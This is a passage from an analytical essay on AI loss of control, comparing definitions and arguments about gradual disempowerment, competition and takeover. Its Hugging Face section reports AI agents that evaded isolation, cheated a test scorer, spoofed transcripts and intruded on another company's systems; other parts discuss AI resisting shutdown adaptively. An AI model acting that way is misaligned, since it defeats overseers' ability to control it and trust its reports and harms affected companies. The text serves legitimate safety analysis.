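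The definition of power depends more clearly on agency. Following Pettit, Oberman measures a person's power against the arbitrary will of the other party, whether or not that party ever uses it. An adviser that always recommended what the person was going to do anyway would do no damage, since the person would still get a value of 1 per round. But their guaranteed value would fall as they relied on the adviser more, because they couldn't resist if it changed. It makes sense to call this loss a form of domination if the adviser has a will, or if a company could change the adviser's instructions tomorrow.

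The mathematics would be the same if nobody had such a will. One can read "the worst messages" simply as the worst that could happen, whether or not anyone intends it, as an engineer asks how a bridge would hold up in the worst possible storm. But then any deep dependence counts as disempowerment. Someone who takes insulin every day could guarantee very little if the supply failed, yet the drug has given them far more power to live as they want. Oberman's overall index of loss gives credit for benefits that the adviser actually provides, so the kind adviser comes out neutral, but the index then no longer treats a lost guarantee as a loss in itself. Explaining why such a loss would be bad even when all goes well requires an agent who could exploit it, though that agent could be the adviser's owner rather than the AI.

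### What the model leaves out

Oberman proves results about a model he calls a deliberate caricature, and he doesn't test it on real users. In the model, reliance is a single number, though a person may trust an assistant about traffic but not about money. The person in the model either obeys a message or ignores it, whereas a real driver told to make an unexpected turn might infer that there is a jam ahead and choose a third route. For people who use advice this way, Oberman's upper limits on the loss still hold, but he leaves open whether greater reliance always reduces what these people can guarantee.

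The harm in the small example also comes from its assumptions. Both the helpful answer and the flattering one direct the person to a task they consider worthless, yet the person approves of both answers. That could happen with an adviser that helps people put off difficult work, but many real users would notice and stop listening. The person in the model can't correct things this way, because their own choices don't affect reliance. The example also assumes the size of the approval bonus, without which the adviser would have no reason to flatter anyone.

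Some omissions probably make the model too optimistic. It compares the person with someone whose unaided skills never decline, but a driver who stops navigating may forget how, and wiping the adviser's memory wouldn't bring those skills back. The model also leaves out changes in what people want, though an adviser that altered a person's preferences might never meet resistance.

The guarantees apply to one relationship at a time. A cap on reliance works only if the conversation cannot influence it, but the people who would set and enforce a cap for a whole society also use such advisers. Oberman leaves open whether any cap could remain independent on that scale.

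## What is lost in a loss of control, and whether anything must hold it

A driver who relies on a navigation assistant until they can no longer find the way alone has lost an ability that nobody took from them. Researchers and governments use *loss of control* for dangers like this and for AI systems that escape from their developers. The phrase suits a goal-free argument, because a car can go out of control without anyone else taking control of it. But a loss of control must last to be a catastrophe, and the reason people can't regain control may bring goals back into the argument.

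### Control over a machine

The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI lists loss of control among the risks that developers must assess. It defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). The definition does not depend on the model's goals, and the Code mentions deception and power-seeking only as two of many possible causes.

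The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts, has a narrower definition, in which AI systems must come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) changed the last part to require that regaining control be either extremely costly or impossible. This settles a question that Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had raised about the old wording, since the definition now includes cases where control could be regained, but only at extreme cost.

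Stix and colleagues also noticed that the EU's definition and the International Report's differ on whether a loss of control has already happened. A coding system wiped a company's entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. By the EU's definition this was arguably a loss of control, since the user couldn't reliably direct the system. By the International Report's it wasn't, because regaining control was easy. Both definitions are hard to use in an argument for catastrophe. The EU's is easy to satisfy, but a wiped database is far from a catastrophe. A loss of control in the International Report's sense is much closer to one, but anyone who relies on that definition has to explain why people couldn't simply take control back.

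One response is to treat loss of control as a matter of degree. In an interview for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an AI policy practitioner called the term "poorly defined to date" and said that it covers a very wide spectrum. At the mild end is a chatbot that gets round one of its restrictions. Stix and colleagues grade events by *severity*, meaning how many people they affect and how badly, and by *persistence*, meaning how hard they are to interrupt. Persistence has two parts, because people may have to stop the AI from doing anything more and also stop a harmful process that it has already started. The grades are:

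- *deviation*, which does some harm but is easy to contain;
- *bounded* loss of control, which does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain;
- *strict* loss of control, which is as severe and permanent as possible, as when humanity dies out.

These grades are based on a review of 130 works. Forty of the scenarios in them fitted at least one of four governance definitions, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage, and four of those 12 ended in human extinction. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in damage, adapted from a threshold the US government has used for national-level events.

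The method separates severity from persistence less well than the definitions do. Stix and colleagues use the same estimate of economic damage for both because they consider the two roughly equivalent in these scenarios. All 12 scenarios therefore lie on one diagonal line, and the graph has no terrible event that ends quickly or mild one that never ends. They also leave human disempowerment out of the taxonomy because it is so uncertain, although many goal-free arguments end there, with people surviving but permanently losing most of their influence. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) does allow for this outcome. According to a footnote, cases where people can't regain control need not end in extinction or catastrophe, and humanity might instead be completely marginalised indefinitely.

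### Ceding control and losing a fight for it

The 2025 International Report distinguishes two kinds of loss of control. In *passive* loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems whose decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to allow or encourage meaningful oversight. In *active* loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine control. People might design or instruct a system to do this, but researchers have paid most attention to systems that do it without anyone intending it.

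For example, a bank might let a program decide on loans while its staff approve whatever the program recommends. If the staff have forgotten how to assess an application, and nobody checks the results, the bank has passively lost control of its lending. The loss would be active if the program hid its worst decisions from the staff. Passive loss doesn't require the AI to have goals. Active loss, in the International Report's wording, requires only behaviour, so a computer virus that disables antivirus software would arguably qualify, even though it is at most goal-directed in the weak sense.

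*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers both kinds of loss of control but words the active kind more strongly, describing it as AI systems undermining control measures "in pursuit of their own goals". Under that wording, predicting active loss of control means predicting AI systems with goals. The statement also includes a third possibility, in which people deliberately release a highly agentic system. The system does not have to escape in that case, but the danger still comes from what it does once it is free.

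*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a state in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. An AI with no goals could meet this definition just by being unpredictable. But the paper assesses only power-seeking systems and leaves out passive loss of control entirely, because a system that resists correction is "qualitatively harder to recover from" than one that is only unpredictable.

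They then examined 19 studies of eight properties that such a system would need, including agency, self-preservation and strategic deception. Three raters judged whether each study measured the property, covered all of it, and was likely to hold outside the laboratory. Overall they call loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence and isn't a probability. Most of the eight properties got the same grade. The evidence on AI systems copying themselves was contradictory, and the evidence on *situational awareness*, a system's knowledge of its own circumstances, was slightly against it. No study scored well on whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory, and the systems tested were available by mid-2025, so they are well behind current ones.

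Uuk and colleagues write that agency plays an integral role in every account of loss of control they identified. This was almost bound to happen, because they set out to study scenarios with power-seeking AI. Their conclusion applies to the standard argument, but it isn't evidence for or against a goal-free version. Studies that would bear on that version, such as studies of whether people keep checking decisions they have delegated, were outside their scope.

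### Setting goals and reaching them

All of these definitions concern control over AI systems. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, 2026) think people care more about being able to get what they want than about controlling any particular machine. For example, a farmer with a great harvest will still be hungry if he can't cook. Chin and colleagues therefore define control as the ability to set and reliably achieve goals that are plausibly attainable but not inevitable.

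Under this definition, humanity doesn't control the sunrise, because the sun would rise anyway, and nobody controls whether they win an honest lottery, because they can't do it reliably. The definition also separates the *entity*, which sets the goals, from the *system* it uses to achieve them. If an office manager wants the building to stay within two degrees of 20°C, the manager is the entity, and the thermostat and heating are the system. By this standard, the thermostat isn't in control of anything, because it doesn't set goals.

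An entity needs four things to be in control. A town that wants clean drinking water illustrates them.

- *Setting and resetting goals.* The town must be able to decide what counts as clean, and to change its mind when scientists discover a new pollutant.
- *A control loop.* Somebody or something must keep measuring the water, deciding what to do about the results, and doing it.
- *Requisite variety.* The cyberneticist Ross Ashby's term means that a system must have enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it. The treatment plant must cope with floods as well as ordinary rain, and tests once a year won't catch a leak in time.
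- *Aligned goals.* The contractors who run the plant must not be aiming at something that conflicts with clean water, such as the lowest possible spending on filters.

AI could interfere with any of the four without taking control of anything. One example from Chin and colleagues is courts that receive too much fake evidence made with AI. Suppose a court can check 100 documents a week and normally receives 80. If AI fakes raise the number to 120, the backlog grows by 20 a week and exceeds a thousand within a year, and the court can no longer do its job. The people who submit the fakes want to win their own cases, the programs that write them needn't have goals, and nobody runs the court in the judges' place. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption is enough.

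This removes goals from the AI's side of the argument but adds them to the human side, since we can't tell whether people have lost control without knowing what they were trying to do. The change helps a goal-free argument because critics of the standard argument doubt that machines will have lasting aims, while hardly anyone doubts that people want things like clean water. But relying on human goals is harder to defend when the entity losing control is larger. Chin and colleagues count research communities, corporations and humanity itself as possible entities, and allow observers to infer a group's goals from its behaviour. Humanity has no way of making decisions comparable to a corporate board setting targets, so it is less clear what humanity could do before a loss of control that it couldn't do after.

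Chin and colleagues mention a related objection, that people can't lose control of AI if they never had it. They would answer that control comes in degrees and depends on who has it and at what level. A lorry driver may have complete control over the lorry but none over the route, which the delivery company sets. Humanity may never have controlled its future as a whole, but governments, towns and families have controlled parts of it, and they could lose that control.

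Another difficulty is that Chin and colleagues require goals to be plausibly attainable, but leave it to the context and the people who set the goals to determine which ones are. Imagine a village that used to choose its own crops and now depends on food from an automated supplier. If the villagers come to see choosing crops as unrealistic, and aim only to be at the front of the queue for food, they may achieve their goals as reliably as ever. Chin and colleagues do count losing the ability to set goals in one area of life as a partial loss of control. But to apply this to the village, we have to compare the villagers' goals with their earlier ones, much as Oberman measures a person's loss by the preferences they had at the start.

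The definition is also very broad. Chin and colleagues say that loss of control in their sense has existed for a long time, and that AI far below superintelligence can cause it. So showing that people will lose some control to AI is a small part of showing there will be a catastrophe. The loss would also have to be lasting, happen on a huge scale, and affect things that people can't do without.

### Brakes, markets and prisons

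Philosophers often treat control as something an agent has. Dennett (2019) observed in a lecture that a pilot who flies a drone from the ground depends on feedback about the effects of every button press. He and the philosopher Keith Frankish imagine moving the pilot's controls on board, step by step, until no agent but the drone itself controls it. At every stage, somebody or something is in control. One could also require that a controller *want* the controlled thing to be in a certain state and be able to bring that state about. Chin and colleagues' definition is close to this, since the goals in it are desired states of the world.

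A condition for having control doesn't guarantee that somebody always meets it, so one agent can lose control without another gaining it. Three cases illustrate this.

If a car's brakes fail on a hill, the driver still wants to stop at the bottom, sees the junction and presses the pedal. Only the last step in the control loop is missing, because the pedal no longer slows the car. The driver has lost control, but no one else has gained it, since gravity determines where the car goes without having any preference about it.

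A market can crash even when every trading program does exactly what its owner wanted. Suppose a share costs 100, and each sale lowers the price by 1. Forty programs hold the share. The first is set to sell if the price falls to 99, the second at 98, and so on down to 60. When one nervous investor sells, the price falls to 99, the first program sells, and the price falls to 98. After the fortieth program has sold, the price is 59. Each owner had a sensible reason for the instruction, which was to limit losses. Every owner could have switched their program off, so by the EU's definition nobody lost control of a model. Yet investors as a group lost control of the price, and nobody else gained that control.

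A prison run by its inmates is the only one of these cases in which someone else gains control. The warden can't decide who eats first or who works in the kitchen, because the inmates' leaders decide. They have *power over* the other inmates, and perhaps over the guards, and they will respond if the warden tries to take control back. But a warden can also lose control without anyone gaining it, as in a riot where nobody obeys anybody.

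The phrase "outside of anyone's control" fits the riot better than the prison that the inmates run, because the inmates' leaders control that prison. When the phrase applies to a powerful AI that governs people, "anyone" has to mean any human. Barrett and colleagues mention another term that fits this case, *control inversion*, meaning that the AI comes to control the people who used to control it. Bales calls this case domination, and it does need an agent.

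Engineers have long used "loss of control" both when someone else takes control and when nobody does. Stix and colleagues found that in the car industry the phrase covers a skid that takes a car off its intended path, and in spaceflight it covers a space station that nobody can steer after a collision with debris. Nobody gains control in either case, but in defence the phrase can mean that an enemy has taken over a nuclear weapon.

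Barrett and colleagues use an approach from accident research that treats a plant, an aircraft or an organisation as a set of controllers that keep a process within safety limits. Control is lost when the process goes outside those limits, whether or not a rival controller takes over. They stress that this can happen even if every AI in the system works exactly as its developers trained it to. By that standard the brakes, the crash and the prison are all losses of control, so the phrase by itself doesn't imply that an agent is involved or that the loss will last for any particular time.

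### Why people might never get control back

People recover from most losses of control. The car eventually stops, and an exchange that halts trading when the price reaches 90 gives the owners of the other programs time to switch them off. An argument for existential catastrophe needs a reason why people couldn't recover. The four common reasons are that people depend on the AI too much to switch it off, that it acts too fast, that nobody understands it, and that it resists, though only resistance clearly involves an agent.

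**Dependence.** Chin and colleagues expect people to lose skills after long use of AI, and organisations to dismiss staff whom AI can't really replace. If 5% of the remaining people who can run a power grid by hand retire each year and nobody trains successors, only 21% will be left after thirty years. Switching off the AI that runs the grid would then cause blackouts, whether or not the AI had any preference about being switched off. Recovery is also harder when systems depend on one another. The 2026 International Report gives the example of New York after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when the airports reopened fairly quickly but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept staff from getting to work.

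Dependence on AI makes it expensive to take control back, but not impossible. People can train new operators while the AI keeps running the power stations, then take over one station at a time. An AI with no goals would do nothing to prevent this, and might even teach the new operators. If people never start, it will be because they don't think it is worth the cost, or because no firm or country wants to be the first to pay it, which is a problem of delegation under competition.

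Speed can turn a small mistake into an enormous one before anybody reacts, even if no agent is involved. Suppose a faulty program copies itself, and people need a day to notice and respond. If the number of copies doubles every week, the delay adds about 10% to it. If it doubles every hour, one copy becomes nearly 17 million. Once people do respond, they can bring the number down only if they remove copies faster than new ones appear. Speed explains why they were too late to prevent the damage, but being late matters most if they can't repair it.

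Opacity hides the reasons for regaining control, but it doesn't stop people from doing so, because they can unplug a machine that they don't understand. The bank's staff won't ask for their old jobs back if they can't tell that the program is lending badly. Together with dependence, opacity could make a loss of control last a very long time, because people would know exactly what they would lose by switching the system off and have only a vague idea of what they would gain.

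Chin and colleagues draw a distinction that helps decide whether people have lost control of AI systems they could switch off at any time. A system's *intrinsic variety* is what it can do, and its *effective variety* is what it will actually do, given how it makes decisions. A heater that could warm the house in a blizzard but never runs at full power leaves the house cold. In their view, effective variety is what matters, so a society that could switch off its AI systems but never would is not in control of them. That is reasonable for predicting what will happen, but it makes the permanence of the loss depend on human choices, which can change after a scandal, an election or a bad enough accident.

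If people repeatedly try to shut a system down, and each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, they have an 89% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and will almost certainly succeed eventually. If the system instead adapts after each failure, so that the chance halves every time, to 10%, 5% and so on, the probability that they ever succeed is only about 35%, however often they try. This kind of adaptive resistance is the best reason to expect a loss of control to be permanent, and it is why Uuk and colleagues concentrate on systems that resist.

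The calculation doesn't include why the chance falls, so it doesn't require planning. Bacteria that become resistant to one antibiotic after another can also lower the chance, without representing anything. But selection alone is slow to overcome a new countermeasure. To stay ahead of people as determined and inventive as they would be if their survival were at stake, a system would probably have to foresee some of their moves. It would need agency in the strong sense, and aims that last as long as people keep trying.

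The damage from a loss of control can also make the loss permanent. Stix and colleagues' second part of persistence covers harm that continues after people have stopped the system that caused it, as an engineered virus would continue to spread. If such harm killed everyone, nobody would be left to regain control, whether or not the AI had resisted.

Stix and colleagues use this kind of possibility to argue that loss of control doesn't depend on misaligned goals. They expect people to give AI systems more and more access to important infrastructure, until society reaches a *state of vulnerability* in which loss of control needs only a trigger. The trigger could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", meaning a fault that has nothing to do with the AI's aims. Even if researchers learned to give AI systems the right aims, faults would still occur now and then. If a serious fault has a 1% chance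 of occurring each year, the chance of at least one within a century is about 63%.

This is a sound argument that there will be accidents, and it doesn't depend on agents. But it doesn't establish that an accident would be a strict rather than a bounded loss of control. A fault that shut down every power station in a country would be a disaster, but nothing would be working to stop engineers from restarting them. For a malfunction to be an existential catastrophe, it would have to do irreparable damage to nearly everybody before anyone could interrupt it. Some faults might do this, for instance in a system that controls nuclear weapons, but the argument then depends on the particular system and how much people have connected to it.

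The argument therefore doesn't need the notion of a goal when regaining control would be "extremely costly", since dependence, speed and opacity are enough to explain such a loss. When regaining control would be "impossible", the argument can do without the notion only if the damage is irreparable. If people survive and keep trying to regain control, the argument needs something that keeps defeating them, and explaining why they fail requires the notion of a goal again.

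### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented recent case of AI agents behaving in ways their developer had not intended. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, described it in the usual language, as agents that escaped OpenAI's control. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

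OpenAI had been running the agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in environments that it meant to keep isolated from each other. According to the summary of METR's findings in noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them took part in the attack. (Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) puts the number of agents in the "thousands", which seems too high.) Their aim seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked. In his summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that they had a way of cheating on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scorer to accept it.

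The incident was a loss of control by the EU's definition, because OpenAI couldn't reliably direct the agents during it. It doesn't meet the International Report's definition, since it was over within days and left no lasting obstacle to regaining control. On Stix and colleagues' scale it was a deviation, unless it turns out to have caused more than about $1.4 billion of damage. Under Chin and colleagues' approach, two companies lost control of different things. OpenAI couldn't keep its agents isolated or trust its test results, and Hugging Face couldn't keep intruders out. The agents also briefly held control, at least in a narrow sense, because they could do things on other people's systems that they should not have been able to do.

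The agents' behavior is closer to strong than to weak goal-directedness. A thermostat, which is weakly goal-directed, also returns to its target after a disturbance, but always in the same way. These agents divided up the work, changed their methods when something failed, and acted on expectations about how the scorer would respond. In Ngo's terms, they had planning, flexibility and some sensitivity to distant effects. This meets the strong sense except for one requirement, that a system keep the same ends across many situations. The aim the investigators reconstructed concerned one test, and an agent that wants only a good result on a test has little reason to stay in operation after the test ends.

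So the agents resemble a chess program, which plans very well toward a goal that exists only on the board. But unlike a chess program, they treated something outside the test, another company's computers, as a means of doing well on it. This weakens a reassuring argument, made by Boudry and others, that the narrow, short-sighted targets of AI systems are unlike the drives that make living things dangerous. The incident shows that a system can pursue a narrow target by wide-ranging means. However, it doesn't show that narrow targets lead to lasting takeovers, which would require agents to keep resisting after the task is over.

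Of the four obstacles to regaining control, speed and opacity were clearly present. The agents needed only hours to find a way to cheat, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The spoofing also makes it harder to know what the agents were after, since transcripts are part of the evidence about motive. Dependence hardly mattered, because a company can stop a test without causing a blackout. The agents tried to deceive the scorer, but that is far less than defeating every attempt to shut them down.

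It isn't clear why the agents behaved like this. Training may have rewarded similar tricks often enough to make them a habit, which would fit the proxy argument. Or the agents may have used a general ability to plan and worked out that exploiting the scorer was the quickest way to a high score. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says that independent researchers would need to run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for similar incidents. They could also remove parts of the training data and train again. If the behaviour disappeared along with the examples of cheating, it would look like a habit produced by the scoring. If the agents kept finding ways round obstacles, even in unfamiliar tasks, that would be better evidence of the kind of agency the standard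 argument relies on.

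## Harm from competition and delegation that no one intends

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something their developer never asked for. People might also lose control to AI systems that mostly do what their owners ask, if competition keeps pushing the owners to ask for the wrong things. This kind of argument relies on rivalry between firms and between states, which hardly anyone disputes, and requires no claim about machines' motives. Those who make it still have to explain why people who foresee the harm don't prevent it.

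### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, so the process is *robust*. The people leading and the people following can swap places without changing where the group ends up, so the process is also *agent-agnostic*. Critch adds that it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to hold back one member. Similarly, he thinks fixing or shutting down one AI system or company may achieve little if another would take its place.

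Critch prefers not to call these processes agents, but he thinks a robust process probably has a control loop that sustains it. In a market, the loop is competitive pressure, which makes faster producers grow and slower ones disappear. Such a market is goal-directed in the weak sense, like a thermostat. This pressure can also be useful, and Critch endorses a proposal for firms to compete at supplying good regulation.

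Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert), who gave Critch comments on the concept, takes "agent-agnostic" to mean that roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the outcome better than particular agents do. Before asking what any one firm will do, he would ask whether a market has monopolies, unions, and regulators that firms might capture. So the term doesn't mean "without agents", since the walk to the restaurant doesn't need any particular walker but does need people who can find the restaurant.

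### The production web

Critch's main story is about an economy that gradually stops needing people.

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning. Competing companies use it to build management assistants, and managers find that the software can run their staff for them.
2. Firms that keep people in charge fall behind, so nearly every industry automates.
3. Highly automated firms in mining, construction, utilities and robotics trade more and more with each other, because they close deals faster. Together they form a *production web* that can run without anything from outside. One of them builds software that can improve the management assistants.
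4. Within a few years, most of these firms replace all their workers, with generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap.
5. The firms abandon human-run banks as too slow, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts find no harm, because consumers are getting such good prices.
6. People finally agree that the firms are heading for disaster. By then the facilities are everywhere, well defended and essential to everyone's basic needs.
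7. The firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and the machines don't, until nobody can survive.

Critch then describes two variants of the story, both of which end in human extinction. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In the other, banks automate to avoid losing customers, and governments demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either do the same or lose influence.

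He offers two compatible explanations. One is that many agents together destroyed humanity, though none was mainly responsible. The other is that competitive pressure produced processes that excluded people from control and then drove them extinct. The first explanation suggests giving every agent a strong preference against marginalising people, and the second suggests reducing competitive pressure.

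The variants don't show that a real economy would be this robust, because Critch wrote all of them to reach the same end. One reader, who considered the post among the most important on AI risk, doubted its assumption that much of the economy always adopts the most efficient method. Big firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. But it might be enough for the mining, energy and robotics firms to automate, since they could sustain the web alone.

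In a fourth version, which takes about two years, automated organisations plant news stories to improve their bargaining position, give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage opposition, and send armed drones to visit heads of state. These systems plan around the people who might stop them, so they are agents in the strong sense and they seek power. Only the slower versions could therefore support a goal-free argument.

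### Where would the resources go?

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, objected in the discussion under Critch's post that a firm whose AI managers served its shareholders would also automate fully, join the network and produce as efficiently as its rivals. He asked at what point such a firm would use its resources against the shareholders' interests. He argued that competition explains why firms produce and invest a lot, but doesn't determine what anybody does with the proceeds. If food and oxygen were running out, the shareholders would want them, and firms that served the shareholders would try to secure them. Christiano concluded that the AI managers in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary way.

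Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. At first the board regularly meets its automated chief executive to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the firm down, so the board tells the executive to manage without them. The executive may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board insists because its rivals are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but the boards fail to agree to stop.

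In this account, small errors can compound into large ones. Critch observed that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1. If each unsupervised decision preserves 99.99% of the match between what the firm does and what the board wants, the match falls to about 90% after 1,000 decisions, 37% after 10,000, and almost zero after a million. If the board fully corrected the firm after every 1,000 decisions, the match would never fall below 90%.

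Christiano didn't accept that the executive was nearly aligned. He considered a system that keeps its owner happy with each decision while drifting away from what the owner really wants to be a standard example of misalignment. He and Critch were partly disagreeing about what "aligned" means, but the definition affects the remedy. Christiano would make the executive better at knowing and doing what the board wants, while Critch would help the boards reach an agreement.

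A different case answers Christiano's question without relying on drift. Suppose AIs manage a thousand firms, and each AI serves its own firm's shareholders perfectly. Each firm can build a plant that earns its shareholders 10 but drains groundwater, doing 100 of damage spread evenly over the shareholders of all thousand firms. Each firm's shareholders bear only 0.1 of the damage from their own plant, so they gain 9.9 by building it, whatever the others do. But if every firm builds one, each group of shareholders gains 10 and loses 100, even though no AI has misunderstood or disobeyed anybody. A charge of 10 per plant would stop them all, and good AI managers might well propose it, so the harm continues only if the owners can't agree or nobody enforces the agreement.

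The two also disagreed about how much a firm loses by looking after people. Christiano imagined an economy in which owners reinvest 99% of their income on average and one owner reinvests only 95%. He thought that owner's share would halve by the time the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested, the share falls by only about a third. Either way, looking after people costs the owner little. But the boards in Critch's reply have to give up speed as well as income. If a supervised firm grows 2% a month and an equally large unsupervised one grows 3%, the supervised firm has about 24% of their combined business after ten years and 9% after twenty. Critch's story is therefore much more plausible if oversight slows a firm's growth than if it only costs a fixed share of its income.

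Another participant doubted that governments would let the process finish. The participant argued that leaders with honest AI advisers would learn that they themselves were going to die, and that a few great powers control enough of the economy to force a slowdown. Critch was less confident that governments would stop it. He gave at least a 10% chance that competing cultures would loosen control over their technology until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance to a takeover by a single power. In a 2024 passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he put the chance of extinction after a gradual handover at 50%.

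So a failure to coordinate is enough to cause a lot of harm, even with obedient AI, but extinction requires more. If the firms still obeyed, each owner and government could order its own machines to stop, and they would have to keep failing to give that order together while people were running out of air. If the firms no longer obeyed, alignment would have failed too. The story is most believable when both coordination and alignment fail, with competition leading people to accept poorly supervised systems that are then hard to recall.

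### Systems that used to need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) asks more generally what happens when institutions no longer depend on people. The paper calls an institution aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep institutions aligned *explicitly*, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and *implicitly*, because institutions can't function without human work and thought.

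1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. They do so through both kinds of alignment, and the implicit kind is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it disappear.
3. If AI takes over the work and thinking, both kinds weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively.
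5. The systems influence one another, so a failure in one can spread to the others.
6. If they all drift in this way, people may lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, and eventually perhaps even to feed themselves.

Workers have received about 60% of US income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of the US economy. Consumers can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and consumers have money because they work too. If AI does the work, by default most of the money will no longer go to workers. This change might begin before any AI competes with people on its own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that people will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. Those teams might win because they are more efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well.

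Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people remain rich but lose influence, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they can't meet basic needs. The first can lead to the second. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while household spending rises from 70 to 140. Households are twice as rich, but they direct 14% of the economy instead of 70%. If the price of land rises in proportion to the economy, land becomes ten times as expensive, so household spending can buy only a fifth as much of it as before. Households that own land gain from the higher price, so the outcome also depends on who owns the land and whether the law still protects their ownership.

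They argue that culture's dependence on people limited how destructive an idea could be, because an ideology that ruined its followers' communities tended to disappear with them. AI systems that could create and spread ideas themselves would remove that limit. Their early example is Sydney, the volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts became part of the training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies.

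States have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and the officials and soldiers could refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes from AI companies to a *rentier state*, which is funded by oil revenue and can care less about what its citizens think. Such a state could make up for lost wages by paying everybody an income, but this would give it economic leverage over its citizens while they were losing their leverage over it.

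The comparison supports the second claim, but dependence isn't the only thing that keeps states accountable. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work. A defender of the argument could reply that pensioners have votes and working relatives, and that human officials and police officers uphold election results. That reply is reasonable, but it implies that people's influence may last a good while after their labour has lost its value, provided that people still run the courts and the police.

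Kulveit and colleagues say the process could happen "not by any deliberate or even agentic action by AIs", because people and institutions would only have to follow their local incentives. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and leaves open who or what is responsible for it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI with the objective of serving people's welfare could reach the same end state without any competition, because the objective barely penalizes taking away people's power to overrule it. That argument involves a strategic agent, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe many people making ordinary decisions.

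### Accumulating damage and the people who object

In gradual disempowerment, institutions can keep working very well, but not for people's benefit. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) describes how institutions could instead break down. She contrasts the *decisive* hypothesis, in which one abrupt event ends humanity's prospects, with an *accumulative* one, in which many smaller harms wear down society's resilience until some event triggers a collapse from which it can't recover. These harms include manipulation, security failures, surveillance, loss of trust, lost jobs and violations of rights, and none of them has to be existential on its own.

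Suppose shocks larger than 10 hit a country once a century on average, and shocks larger than 5 once a decade. If the country can absorb any shock up to 10, its yearly risk of collapse is about 1%. If years of fraud and distrust halve what it can absorb, the risk rises to about 10%, even though shocks are no more frequent and nothing aims at the collapse. But the country could rebuild its resilience after each harm, so the hypothesis needs a reason why it doesn't.

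Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this complaint about both accounts. He wants them to specify *social mechanisms*, the recurrent ways people and institutions affect how a technology spreads and what it does. He says the many feedback loops in both accounts only make things worse. People interpret what is happening to them and organise. If depositors believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. A widely shared belief that AI will take everyone's job could also change events before the belief came true.

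His historical examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers of the Swing Riots, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood's writers went on strike for rules about AI. He imagines people who depend on the AI industry forming a political bloc to defend it, and people who have lost work or autonomy forming another to fight it. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths, whereas Kulveit and colleagues predict a disempowerment that is "global and permanent". In the most extreme case he describes, a *social singularity*, people react so strongly to the expected arrival of superintelligent AI that they redirect its development before it arrives.

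This criticism matters more for these arguments than for the standard argument. In Carlsmith's account, a revolt may fail because the AI fights back. If no AI is fighting, proponents have to explain what would happen to the revolt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as people losing both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it, and an organised opposition is one such means.

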